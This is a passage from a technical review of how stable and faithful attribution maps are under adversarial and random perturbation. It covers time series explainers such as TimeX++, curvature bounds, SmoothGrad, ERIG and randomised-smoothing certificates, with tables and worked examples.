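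| Dataset | Coordinates | Changed to target label | AUPRC | AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 400 | 1.4%, 84.6% | 0.786, 0.258 | 0.730, 0.318 |
| SeqComb-UV | 200 | 2.7%, 50.2% | 0.471, 0.465 | 0.585, 0.575 |
| SeqComb-MV | 800 | 9.0%, 74.5% | 0.452, 0.484 | 0.546, 0.527 |
| ECG | 360 | 9.3%, 94.6% | 0.636, 0.639 | 0.427, 0.431 |

PGD reduces the map's agreement with the reference far more than noise does on LowVar, and about as much on SeqComb-UV and ECG. On SeqComb-MV, agreement is slightly higher after PGD. PGD changed nearly all the labels on ECG, yet agreement there was no lower than after noise, so the density of the changes alone doesn't explain the loss on LowVar.

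TimeX's AUPRC on LowVar is also much lower after PGD (0.213) than after noise (0.632), but on ECG it is nearly the same (0.320 after PGD and 0.317 after noise). IG's AUPRC on ECG also differs little, at 0.199 after PGD and 0.197 after noise.

The number of coordinates doesn't explain the loss either, since SeqComb-MV has twice as many as LowVar. Two further datasets suggest the same. Their relevant cells aren't known, so the reference is the top 10% of the clean explanation, and the clean map should agree with it almost by construction. After PGD, AUPRC with TimeX++ is 0.696 on PAM (activity recordings) and 0.658 on Epilepsy (brain recordings). PAM has 57 times as many coordinates per series as Epilepsy, and PGD also reached the target label much more often on PAM (60% against 19%).

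AUR shows that PGD on LowVar lowers attribution inside the window as well as adding it elsewhere. The average score inside the window is 0.73 after noise and 0.32 after PGD. The theorem can't explain this drop because its proof leaves out all the terms inside the window.

### How much agreement was there before the attack?

The comparison of noise with PGD doesn't include the clean AUPRC, so it doesn't show how much either one lowered it. *TimeX++* reports clean values of 0.847 on SeqComb-UV and 0.660 on ECG. On LowVar, it reports an improvement of 8.91% over the strongest competing explainer. IG scored 0.869 there, so TimeX++ must have scored at least 0.946.

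If Wang and colleagues' explainers were equally good on clean data, noise lowered their scores by at least 0.16 on LowVar, and PGD lowered them by at least 0.69. On ECG, each lowered scores by only about 0.02. On SeqComb-UV, each lowered scores by about 0.38, although noise moved hardly any series to the target label. In that case, the explainer would be fragile under any dense change, whether or not that change attacks the prediction.

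This comparison is rough because the values come from separately trained models. A difference of 0.02 is not meaningful, and the drop on SeqComb-UV may be partly due to a weaker explainer rather than the perturbation. Clean values from the same models would show how much of the drop the perturbation caused.

AUPRC after PGD also varies with the classifier. On SeqComb-MV with TimeX++, it is 0.484 for the transformer, 0.429 for a convolutional network and 0.085 for TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained time series model. There are no results for noise on the last two, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the attack.

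### Did the evidence move to another place?

The way LowVar defines its classes is a more likely explanation. Each class depends on the average value of a short stretch of low-variance noise and on the sensor where that stretch occurs. Two classes use sensor 0 and the other two use sensor 1, so when the attacker draws a random target from the three wrong labels, two of the three belong to the other sensor.

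After a successful attack of this kind, the model predicts a class whose evidence should be on the other sensor. A faithful explanation of the new prediction would no longer highlight the old window, so AUPRC and AUR would both fall even if the explainer worked perfectly.

There is less reason to expect the map to move in the other datasets. In SeqComb-UV, every class but one is defined by whether two stretches rise or fall, so changing one trend changes the label but not the location of the evidence. The remaining class has no such stretches. In ECG, the reference for both abnormal classes is the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat.

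This would explain why only LowVar has a large gap between noise and PGD, but it remains a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues' results average over the targets, so they don't test this. One could test it by comparing attacks on LowVar that keep the class on the same sensor with attacks that move it to the other sensor. If the map leaves the window in both cases, the change of sensor isn't the reason.

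IG maps also depend on which class is explained. After an attack, this could be the original class or the newly predicted one. With two classes, the choice doesn't affect absolute scores, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so their IG maps are exact negatives of each other. With four classes, the maps can highlight different cells. TimeX and TimeX++ compute their scores without a class label, so a change in their maps must come from the altered series.

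*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* argues that an unrestricted search for a different label tends to insert noise into the parts of the series that the explanation had discarded. If the model responds to that noise, some of the attribution should move there, and the off-window scores would correctly show how the attack worked.

Wang and colleagues also conclude from the theorem that keeping an explanation inside the window gets harder as d grows, if an attack can change every coordinate. Their own baseline, ADV², makes this less convincing. This attack, originally designed for images, adds a penalty for moving away from the reference explanation. With TimeX++ and TimesFM 2.5 on LowVar, it changed 99.9% of the labels and left an AUPRC of 0.776, compared with 0.502 for PGD. On the original transformer, the AUPRC was 0.617 for ADV² and 0.258 for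 PGD, though ADV² changed slightly fewer labels. An attack optimised to stay close to the reference explanation can evidently spread attribution much less than one aimed only at the label.

### Spread as a sign of an adversarial input

If attacks on the prediction reliably spread attribution, a monitor could use the attribution map to detect them. *ML-LOO* (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing the maps of natural images with those of images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small change that alters the predicted label. For most altered images, the scores were more spread out than for an arbitrary natural image. The paper proposes a detector that applies a threshold to the interquartile range, which is the distance between the score that a quarter of the pixels fall below and the score that three quarters fall below.

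Dispersion measures how much the scores vary, regardless of their positions, so it differs from the theorem's sum. Suppose a map of 1,000 pixels has 100 scores of 1 and 900 scores of 0. Its absolute scores sum to 100, its interquartile range is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.3. If half of the scores are 0.1 and the other half are −0.1, the sum is still 100, but the interquartile range rises to 0.2 and the standard deviation falls to 0.1. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither measure of dispersion. *ML-LOO* found clear differences in both measures, so the attribution for the altered images was not just the same amount spread over more pixels.

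Whether dispersion reveals an attack depends on the explainer. *SoK* (2022), a review of explanation methods in computer security with its own experiments, found that dispersion can reveal adversarial inputs, given a suitable measure and threshold for each dataset. But the dispersion of IG attributions did not separate normal from adversarial images on CIFAR-10. One might have expected IG to fit the theorem best, because it avoids the problem with non-negative scores.

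Two security experts also looked at heatmaps for the review. One saw little difference between those for normal and adversarial images. The other saw attribution concentrated in the normal heatmaps and scattered in the adversarial ones. Two people are too few to establish how well humans can detect attacks this way, but their disagreement suggests that the difference isn't obvious.

Other evidence suggests that attacks concentrate attribution. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) used IG to find the most important features of an image, then gradually hid them. This usually left predictions for normal images unchanged but changed predictions for adversarial images. The attacks included PGD and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single dense sign step like the one in the theorem. The wrong predictions depended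 on a concentration of high-scoring features, and this dependence was stronger for adversarial examples that someone could produce in the physical world.

The two findings are compatible. Ten pixels with scores of 0.5 each can decide a prediction even when 900 others with scores of 0.02 each have a larger total, 18 compared with 5. But a detector based on spread might miss an attack that relies on a few strong features, while Jha and colleagues' test could still find it.

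A normal-looking attribution map does not prove that the input is normal. One expert in the *SoK* study warned that an attacker could adapt to the detector by influencing the distribution of attributions. For time series, Wang and colleagues found that a stable explanation does not guarantee that the prediction is unaltered.

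## What limits how far an attribution can move?

Most defences against attacks on explanations try to shrink the entries of the attribution Jacobian by changing either the model or the explainer. But an explainer that returns the same map for every input has a Jacobian of zero, even though its map contains no information about the input. Any gain in stability therefore needs a check that the map still describes the model.

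### The bend of the output surface

Dombrowski and colleagues derive a limit for saliency, divided by its length so that only its direction counts. Their attacker keeps the output constant, so the input moves along a surface on which the output doesn't change. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, and its direction n can only turn as fast as the surface bends. For softplus networks, they prove that

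‖n(x̃) − n(x)‖ ≤ |λ| × d ≤ βC × d

where λ is the strongest bend (principal curvature) in the neighbourhood, d is the shortest distance from x to x̃ along the surface, β is the sharpness of the softplus, and C depends on the network's weights.

For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the surface is the curve x₁x₂ = 1, which bends most at (1, 1), where its curvature is 0.707. Moving along the curve to (1.1, 0.909) covers a distance of 0.135, so the bound is 0.096. The actual change in direction is 0.095.

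The bound can be much weaker in practice, because two nearly identical pictures can be far apart along a strongly bent surface. The theorem also requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length, because the bend is a second derivative divided by the gradient's length. For example, F = 0.01x₁ + ½x₂² has slopes (0.01, 0) at (0, 0). Raising x₂ by 0.01 changes them to (0.01, 0.01), which turns the saliency map by 45 degrees. Confident predictions often have small gradients, so their maps may be easy to turn even when the second derivatives are modest.

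Since the bound is proportional to β, Dombrowski and colleagues propose computing the explanation on a softplus copy of the network with β around 1. On manipulated images, lowering β recovered a map close to the original for all six explanation methods they tested. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but they found this substantially harder than attacking the unsmoothed map.

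However, the smoothed map explains the softplus copy, not the ReLU network in use. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.45, 0.45), a copy with β = 1 gives both x₁ and x₂ a saliency of about 0.48, although small changes in either have no effect on the ReLU's output. As β approaches 0, the slope of every softplus unit approaches ½, so the copy becomes affine and its saliency map no longer depends on the input. The experiments measured how similar the smoothed maps were to the original ones, which doesn't test whether the smoothed maps describe the ReLU network.

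### Training a less curved network

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up by the same group, changes the network itself, so the map and the model still match. Its basic bound doesn't require a constant output. Saliency can change by at most the length of the path from x to x̃ times the largest Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a fully connected network with L layers, the paper then bounds that norm by

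‖H‖ ≤ Σₘ (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖²) × (‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) × s₁^(L+m−2) × s₂

where m runs from 1 to L, Wₗ holds the weights of layer l, and s₁ and s₂ are the largest sizes of the activation's first and second derivatives. The term for m comes from the bends in layer m. Both input coordinates of a second derivative reach those bends through the layers up to m, so these layers count twice.

Softplus has s₁ = 1 and s₂ = β/4. With two layers of norm 2 and β = 10, the bound is (8 + 16) × 2.5 = 60. Halving β reduces the bound to 30, and halving the weights instead reduces it to 5. This larger reduction is the argument for weight decay, a standard training rule that shrinks the weights a little at every step.

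The formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size. With six layers of norm 5, the largest term alone is about 244 million times s₂. The paper's trained six-layer convolutional networks had Hessian norms between about 0.4 and 500.

A smaller bound doesn't always mean a steadier explanation. Halving the last layer's weights in a network with a linear output halves every slope and every second derivative but leaves the relative importance of the inputs unchanged. Similarly, rescaling the biases and the weights of the first and last layers can turn a softplus network with β = 10 into one with β = 1 that computes the same function. Lowering β helps in practice because training doesn't produce those rescaled weights.

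For ReLU networks the bound above is infinite, so the paper uses the number of kinks to bound the change in saliency instead. If P is the product of the layers' weight norms and a path of constant output crosses K kinks, saliency changes by at most √K × P. But the gradient's length is at most P, so two gradients can never differ by more than 2P. The paper's bound is tighter only when the path crosses fewer than four kinks, which is rare in a large network. Both bounds are proportional to P, so smaller weight norms lower them.

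The paper's third technique adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so the researchers estimate the norm instead. They draw a random vector v, differentiate v·∇F, and square the length of the result. For F = x₁x₂, that squared length is v₁² + v₂², which averages 2 for standard normal v, matching the Hessian's squared norm. The penalty applies only at the training points, so it doesn't bound the norm everywhere, and it works only with smooth activations such as softplus.

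The researchers added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and computed the correlation between the saliency maps before and after. In the results below, the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

| Network | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.62 |
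| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Softplus (β = 0.5), weight decay 0.01 | 72.0% | 0.89 |
| Softplus (β = 10), no weight decay | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| The same with a Hessian penalty of 0.00001 | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| The same with a Hessian penalty of 0.01 | 80.1% | 0.94 |

The Hessian penalty is the most effective of the three techniques. Set to 0.00001, it cut the Hessian norm from about 504 to 8.5 and raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 with almost no loss of accuracy. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* concludes that combining all three techniques works best. But with a penalty of 0.000001 and β = 10, the correlation was 0.73 both with and without weight decay, so at that setting weight decay seems to improve accuracy but not stability.

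In the combined network, the correlation also rose for other explainers, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients (IG), from 0.44 to 0.76 for gradient times input, and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

These results are for random noise. The paper calls the noisy pictures "adversarially perturbed", but nobody searched for the worst change, and an attacker could do more damage. The experiments don't include a faithfulness test. Saliency is still the exact gradient of the new network, so the main drawback of these techniques is that heavy smoothing lowers accuracy.

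### Training on the attribution itself

Robust attribution regularisation, a method from 2019, penalises changes in attribution during training. For each training input x, it searches for a nearby x̃ that makes the penalty large. The penalty is the size of the attribution map produced by applying IG to the training loss, with x as the baseline and x̃ as the input.

Completeness, the property that the scores in that map sum to the change in the loss, relates this to ordinary robustness. If the absolute values of the scores have a small sum, the loss can't change much. The reverse doesn't hold, since scores of 5 and −5 leave the loss unchanged. Adding the signed sum of the scores to the loss at x gives the loss at x̃, which is the objective of adversarial training. Penalising absolute values is stricter because it also discourages changes that cancel.

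Later methods penalise curvature instead of searching for a bad x̃. According to *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, one of these methods penalises only the largest principal curvature, whereas the Hessian norm roughly covers all the principal curvatures. Even after the network that Wang and Kong measured was trained for stable attributions, its map could still change more than the picture did.

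### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, which limits how sensitive any explainer, even one with a hard mask, can be to changes in the input. If a score always lies between 0 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ has a slope of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, in every direction.

This guarantee is weak against a sign step that changes every coordinate by ε. With σ = 0.1, the slope is at most 4. On a series with 300 coordinates, a step with ε = 0.1 has length √300 × 0.1 = 1.73, so the bound allows a change of 6.9 in a score that can't change by more than 1. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.07, which is small enough to be useful.

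Dombrowski and colleagues found that SmoothGrad resists direct attack about as well as their softplus copy. SmoothGrad is slower because it typically needs 10 to 50 forward and backward passes, while the copy needs one.

How well the average describes the input depends on the noise level. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, explain that the gradients of deep networks fluctuate sharply between nearby inputs. With too little noise, the noisy copies of x are too close together for these fluctuations to cancel, and with too much, they are too far from x for their gradients to explain the prediction there.

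Goh and colleagues' own method, SmoothTaylor, also averages over noisy copies, but multiplies each slope by the distance from the copy back to x. They report that, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, it produced less noisy maps than IG and was better at finding regions whose replacement lowers the output. The noise measure adds up differences between neighbouring pixels in one map, so it doesn't measure how the map responds to a change in the picture.

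Averaging can also remove the explanation, as it does when SmoothTaylor is applied to a linear model. The slope wᵢ is the same at every copy and the distances back to x average to zero, so with enough samples every score approaches zero, however important the input. With 150 samples, the scores are random noise whose typical size is proportional to wᵢ.

### Softmax weights along the path

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method of Myana and colleagues, follows the same straight path as IG. At each point, it divides the change in the output among the features using the weights

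wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where gᵢ is the slope in feature i and τ is a temperature. These weights are as even as possible for a required emphasis on large squared slopes. They sum to 1, so the scores satisfy completeness.

For x₁x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives (3, 3). ERIG with τ = 3 gives about (4.13, 1.87) because the slope in x₁ is larger all along the path. With τ = 1,000, the weights are almost equal, and the scores are nearly (3, 3) again.

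Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so ERIG gives credit to features that don't affect the model's output. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at x₁ = 1, IG gives (1, 0), and ERIG with τ = 3 gives (0.58, 0.42).

The paper's theorem limits the two parts of a change in the map separately, to first order. The model response comes from the output rising differently along the path, and the weight variation from the change in the weights. Suppose that the model's output has Lipschitz constant L₁, its gradient has Lipschitz constant L₂, the path has length D and the input moves by a small distance h. The theorem then gives the limits

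model response ≤ (L₁ + ½L₂D) × h

weight variation ≤ L₁²L₂D × h / (2τ)

The second limit starts from the slopes, which change by at most L₂αh at path point α. The squared slopes therefore change by at most about 2L₁L₂αh, and the softmax multiplies this change by at most 1/(2τ). The output rises at a rate of at most L₁D, and averaging α over the path gives the last factor of ½.

With L₁ = L₂ = 1 and D = 10, raising the temperature τ from 3 to 30 leaves the first limit at 6h and lowers the second from 1.67h to 0.17h, so the total falls by only about 20%. The paper doesn't compute L₁ and L₂ for real networks, so its value of τ = 3 comes from experiment.

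### How much more stable is ERIG?

The measured gains are far larger than the theorem suggests. On ResNet101, Myana and colleagues report that random noise changed the map by at most 0.69 for IG and 0.000086 for ERIG, a factor of about 8,000. Much of this difference arises because ERIG's scores are much smaller, and the factor is 28 when the changes are measured relative to the size of the map.

The table gives the largest ratio of relative change in the attribution map to relative change in the picture. All figures come from the paper that proposes ERIG. The attack takes 100 gradient steps from each of three starting points. Like the noise, it can change each coordinate by at most 0.1, and it must leave the predicted class unchanged.

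| Network | IG, noise | ERIG, noise | IG, attack | ERIG, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 1.07 | 117.3 | 1.03 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 1.27 | 65.0 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 2.20 | 40.6 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 4.95 | 52.3 | 4.35 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 1.60 | 65.5 | 4.07 |
| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 0.76 | 77.7 | 1.90 |

ERIG is more stable than IG in every row. The paper's statement that this advantage carries over "unchanged" to attacks is too strong, because on EfficientNet it shrinks from a factor of 15 to less than 5. On a second set of pictures, Oxford-IIIT Pet, however, ERIG has the worst relative stability of six explainers on a vision transformer (26.0, against 10.2 for IG).

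Much of the remaining gain may come from the part of the map that is uniform across pixels. If the weights are nearly equal, every pixel gets nearly the same score, and a small change in the picture raises or lowers all the scores together. A map that divided the output equally among the pixels would do very well on this measure. The paper's noise estimates are consistent with this. On ResNet101, they imply that scores typically vary randomly by about 4 × 10⁻⁹ between neighbouring pixels. If the scores sum to about 1, the average pixel's score is around 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 5,000 times larger.

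Raising the temperature shrinks both the differences between features' scores and the changes in those differences. For x₁x₂, moving the input from (2, 3) to (2.1, 2.9) reduces the gap between the two ERIG scores from 0.075 to 0.061 at τ = 100, and from 0.0075 to 0.0061 at τ = 1,000. The absolute change is ten times smaller at the higher temperature, but the gap shrinks by 19% in both cases. Rescaling the map to make it visible therefore magnifies the change too.

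The attack has a related weakness because it tries to lower the cosine similarity between the two maps, which is close to 1 for any two nearly uniform maps, even if their fine patterns differ. On ResNet101 and ViT-Base, the attack produced no larger relative changes in ERIG than random noise did. It would be fairer to subtract each map's average score before comparing the maps, or to attack the ranking instead.

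Indirect evidence comes from a signed version of ERIG, which multiplies each weight by the sign of the slope and so removes most of the even part. On ResNet101, this raises ERIG's relative instability under noise from 1.07 to 41.6, above IG's 30.3. On EfficientNet and MobileNetV4, the signed version's instability is only slightly below IG's. Losing the even part isn't the only possible cause of the increase, because signs can also flip abruptly when a slope crosses zero.

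### Is the stable map still faithful?

ERIG's ranking of the pixels carries information. Myana and colleagues tested this by revealing or removing pixels in order of their scores. On ResNet101, revealing the top pixels first gave an average confidence of 0.489 for ERIG and 0.395 for IG. Removing them first lowered it to 0.327 for ERIG and 0.388 for IG, where lower is better. On a third test, which measures accuracy as the picture's information returns, IG scored higher, at 0.684 to ERIG's 0.661.

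IDGI, an older method whose weights are proportional to the squared slopes, performed about as well as ERIG on all three tests. At each point on the path, both methods rank the features by the size of their slopes, whatever the temperature. So the squared slopes probably explain most of the gain in faithfulness over IG, and the softmax explains the gain in stability.

FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds built from separate parts, allows a more direct check. Researchers remove one part at a time and compare the drop in the model's output with the importance the explanation gave that part. On a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement in rank, ERIG scored between 0.61 and 0.77 on three networks, and IG between 0.59 and 0.67. ERIG was therefore at least as faithful as IG here, but far from perfect.

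In the temperature experiments, raising τ kept lowering the measured noise, but fidelity and agreement with the object's outline peaked at a middle value of τ and then fell. Myana and colleagues warn that less noise and more stability don't guarantee a faithful explanation.

No single test can settle whether a stabilised map got better or worse, and a small gain or loss on one faithfulness measure is weak evidence. Sarpong and Commey point out that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

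### Certificates

A certificate proves that no change to a given input within a stated distance can move its attribution map, whereas an experiment can only show that a particular attack failed to move it. Certificates usually rely on randomised smoothing, which applies the explainer to many noisy copies of the input and reports an average or a majority vote.

Suppose an averaged score is p, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. After any change of Euclidean length r, the score must lie between

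Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) used bounds of this type to certify how many of the top k pixels must stay in the top k. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.1, a score of 0.9 can't fall below 0.81, and a score of 0.5 can't rise above 0.66. The first pixel is therefore certain to stay ahead of the second. A pixel with a score of 0.7 could fall to 0.55, so its lead over the second isn't certain.

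Pixel-level certificates, which followed in 2025, turn the map for each noisy copy of the input into zeros and ones, then take a majority vote at each pixel. If a share p > ½ of the copies mark a pixel with a one, its vote can't change when the input moves by less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.32.

The true share p is unknown, so the certificate uses a cautious estimate from a limited number of samples. Suppose a cell is marked in all 100 noisy copies of a 300-cell series. To be 99.9% sure about all cells at once, we can claim only that p is at least 0.88, which gives a radius of about 0.30. A dense sign step stays within this radius only if ε is at most 0.017. For a series of 10,200 cells, the limit falls to about 0.0026. More samples or more noise would raise these limits, but more samples take more time, and more noise moves the copies further from the input.

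The guarantee covers the vote, not the map the explainer gives for the original input. It also can't establish faithfulness, because an explainer that marks every cell would get the largest possible radius everywhere.

### Would these methods work for time series?

The experiments above all use images, so they provide no direct evidence about time series explainers. The curvature bounds apply in the same way to IG on a time series classifier. For explainers that don't differentiate the model, other quantities limit how far an attribution can move.

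For TimeX, weight decay on the generator would directly limit how sensitive the scores are to the input, without requiring a bound on second derivatives. Smoothing the classifier being explained would affect the scores only indirectly, through the generator's training.

A stronger sparsity penalty in Dynamask can make the mask less sensitive to the input in absolute terms but more sensitive relative to its own size. In the one-variable example with x = 0.5, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 reduces the mask's slope from 0.99 to 0.005, but it also shrinks the mask from 0.56 to 0.001, so the ratio of slope to mask more than doubles.

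Noise averaging and certificates apply to any explainer, but they are slow when the explainer is, because they run it on many noisy copies of the input. At the speed that Crabbé and van der Schaar measured for Dynamask, averaging over 50 copies would take about 13 minutes per series, and a certificate based on 1,000 copies would take more than four hours. TimeX needs only one pass through its generator per copy, so it is a more practical choice for a first test.
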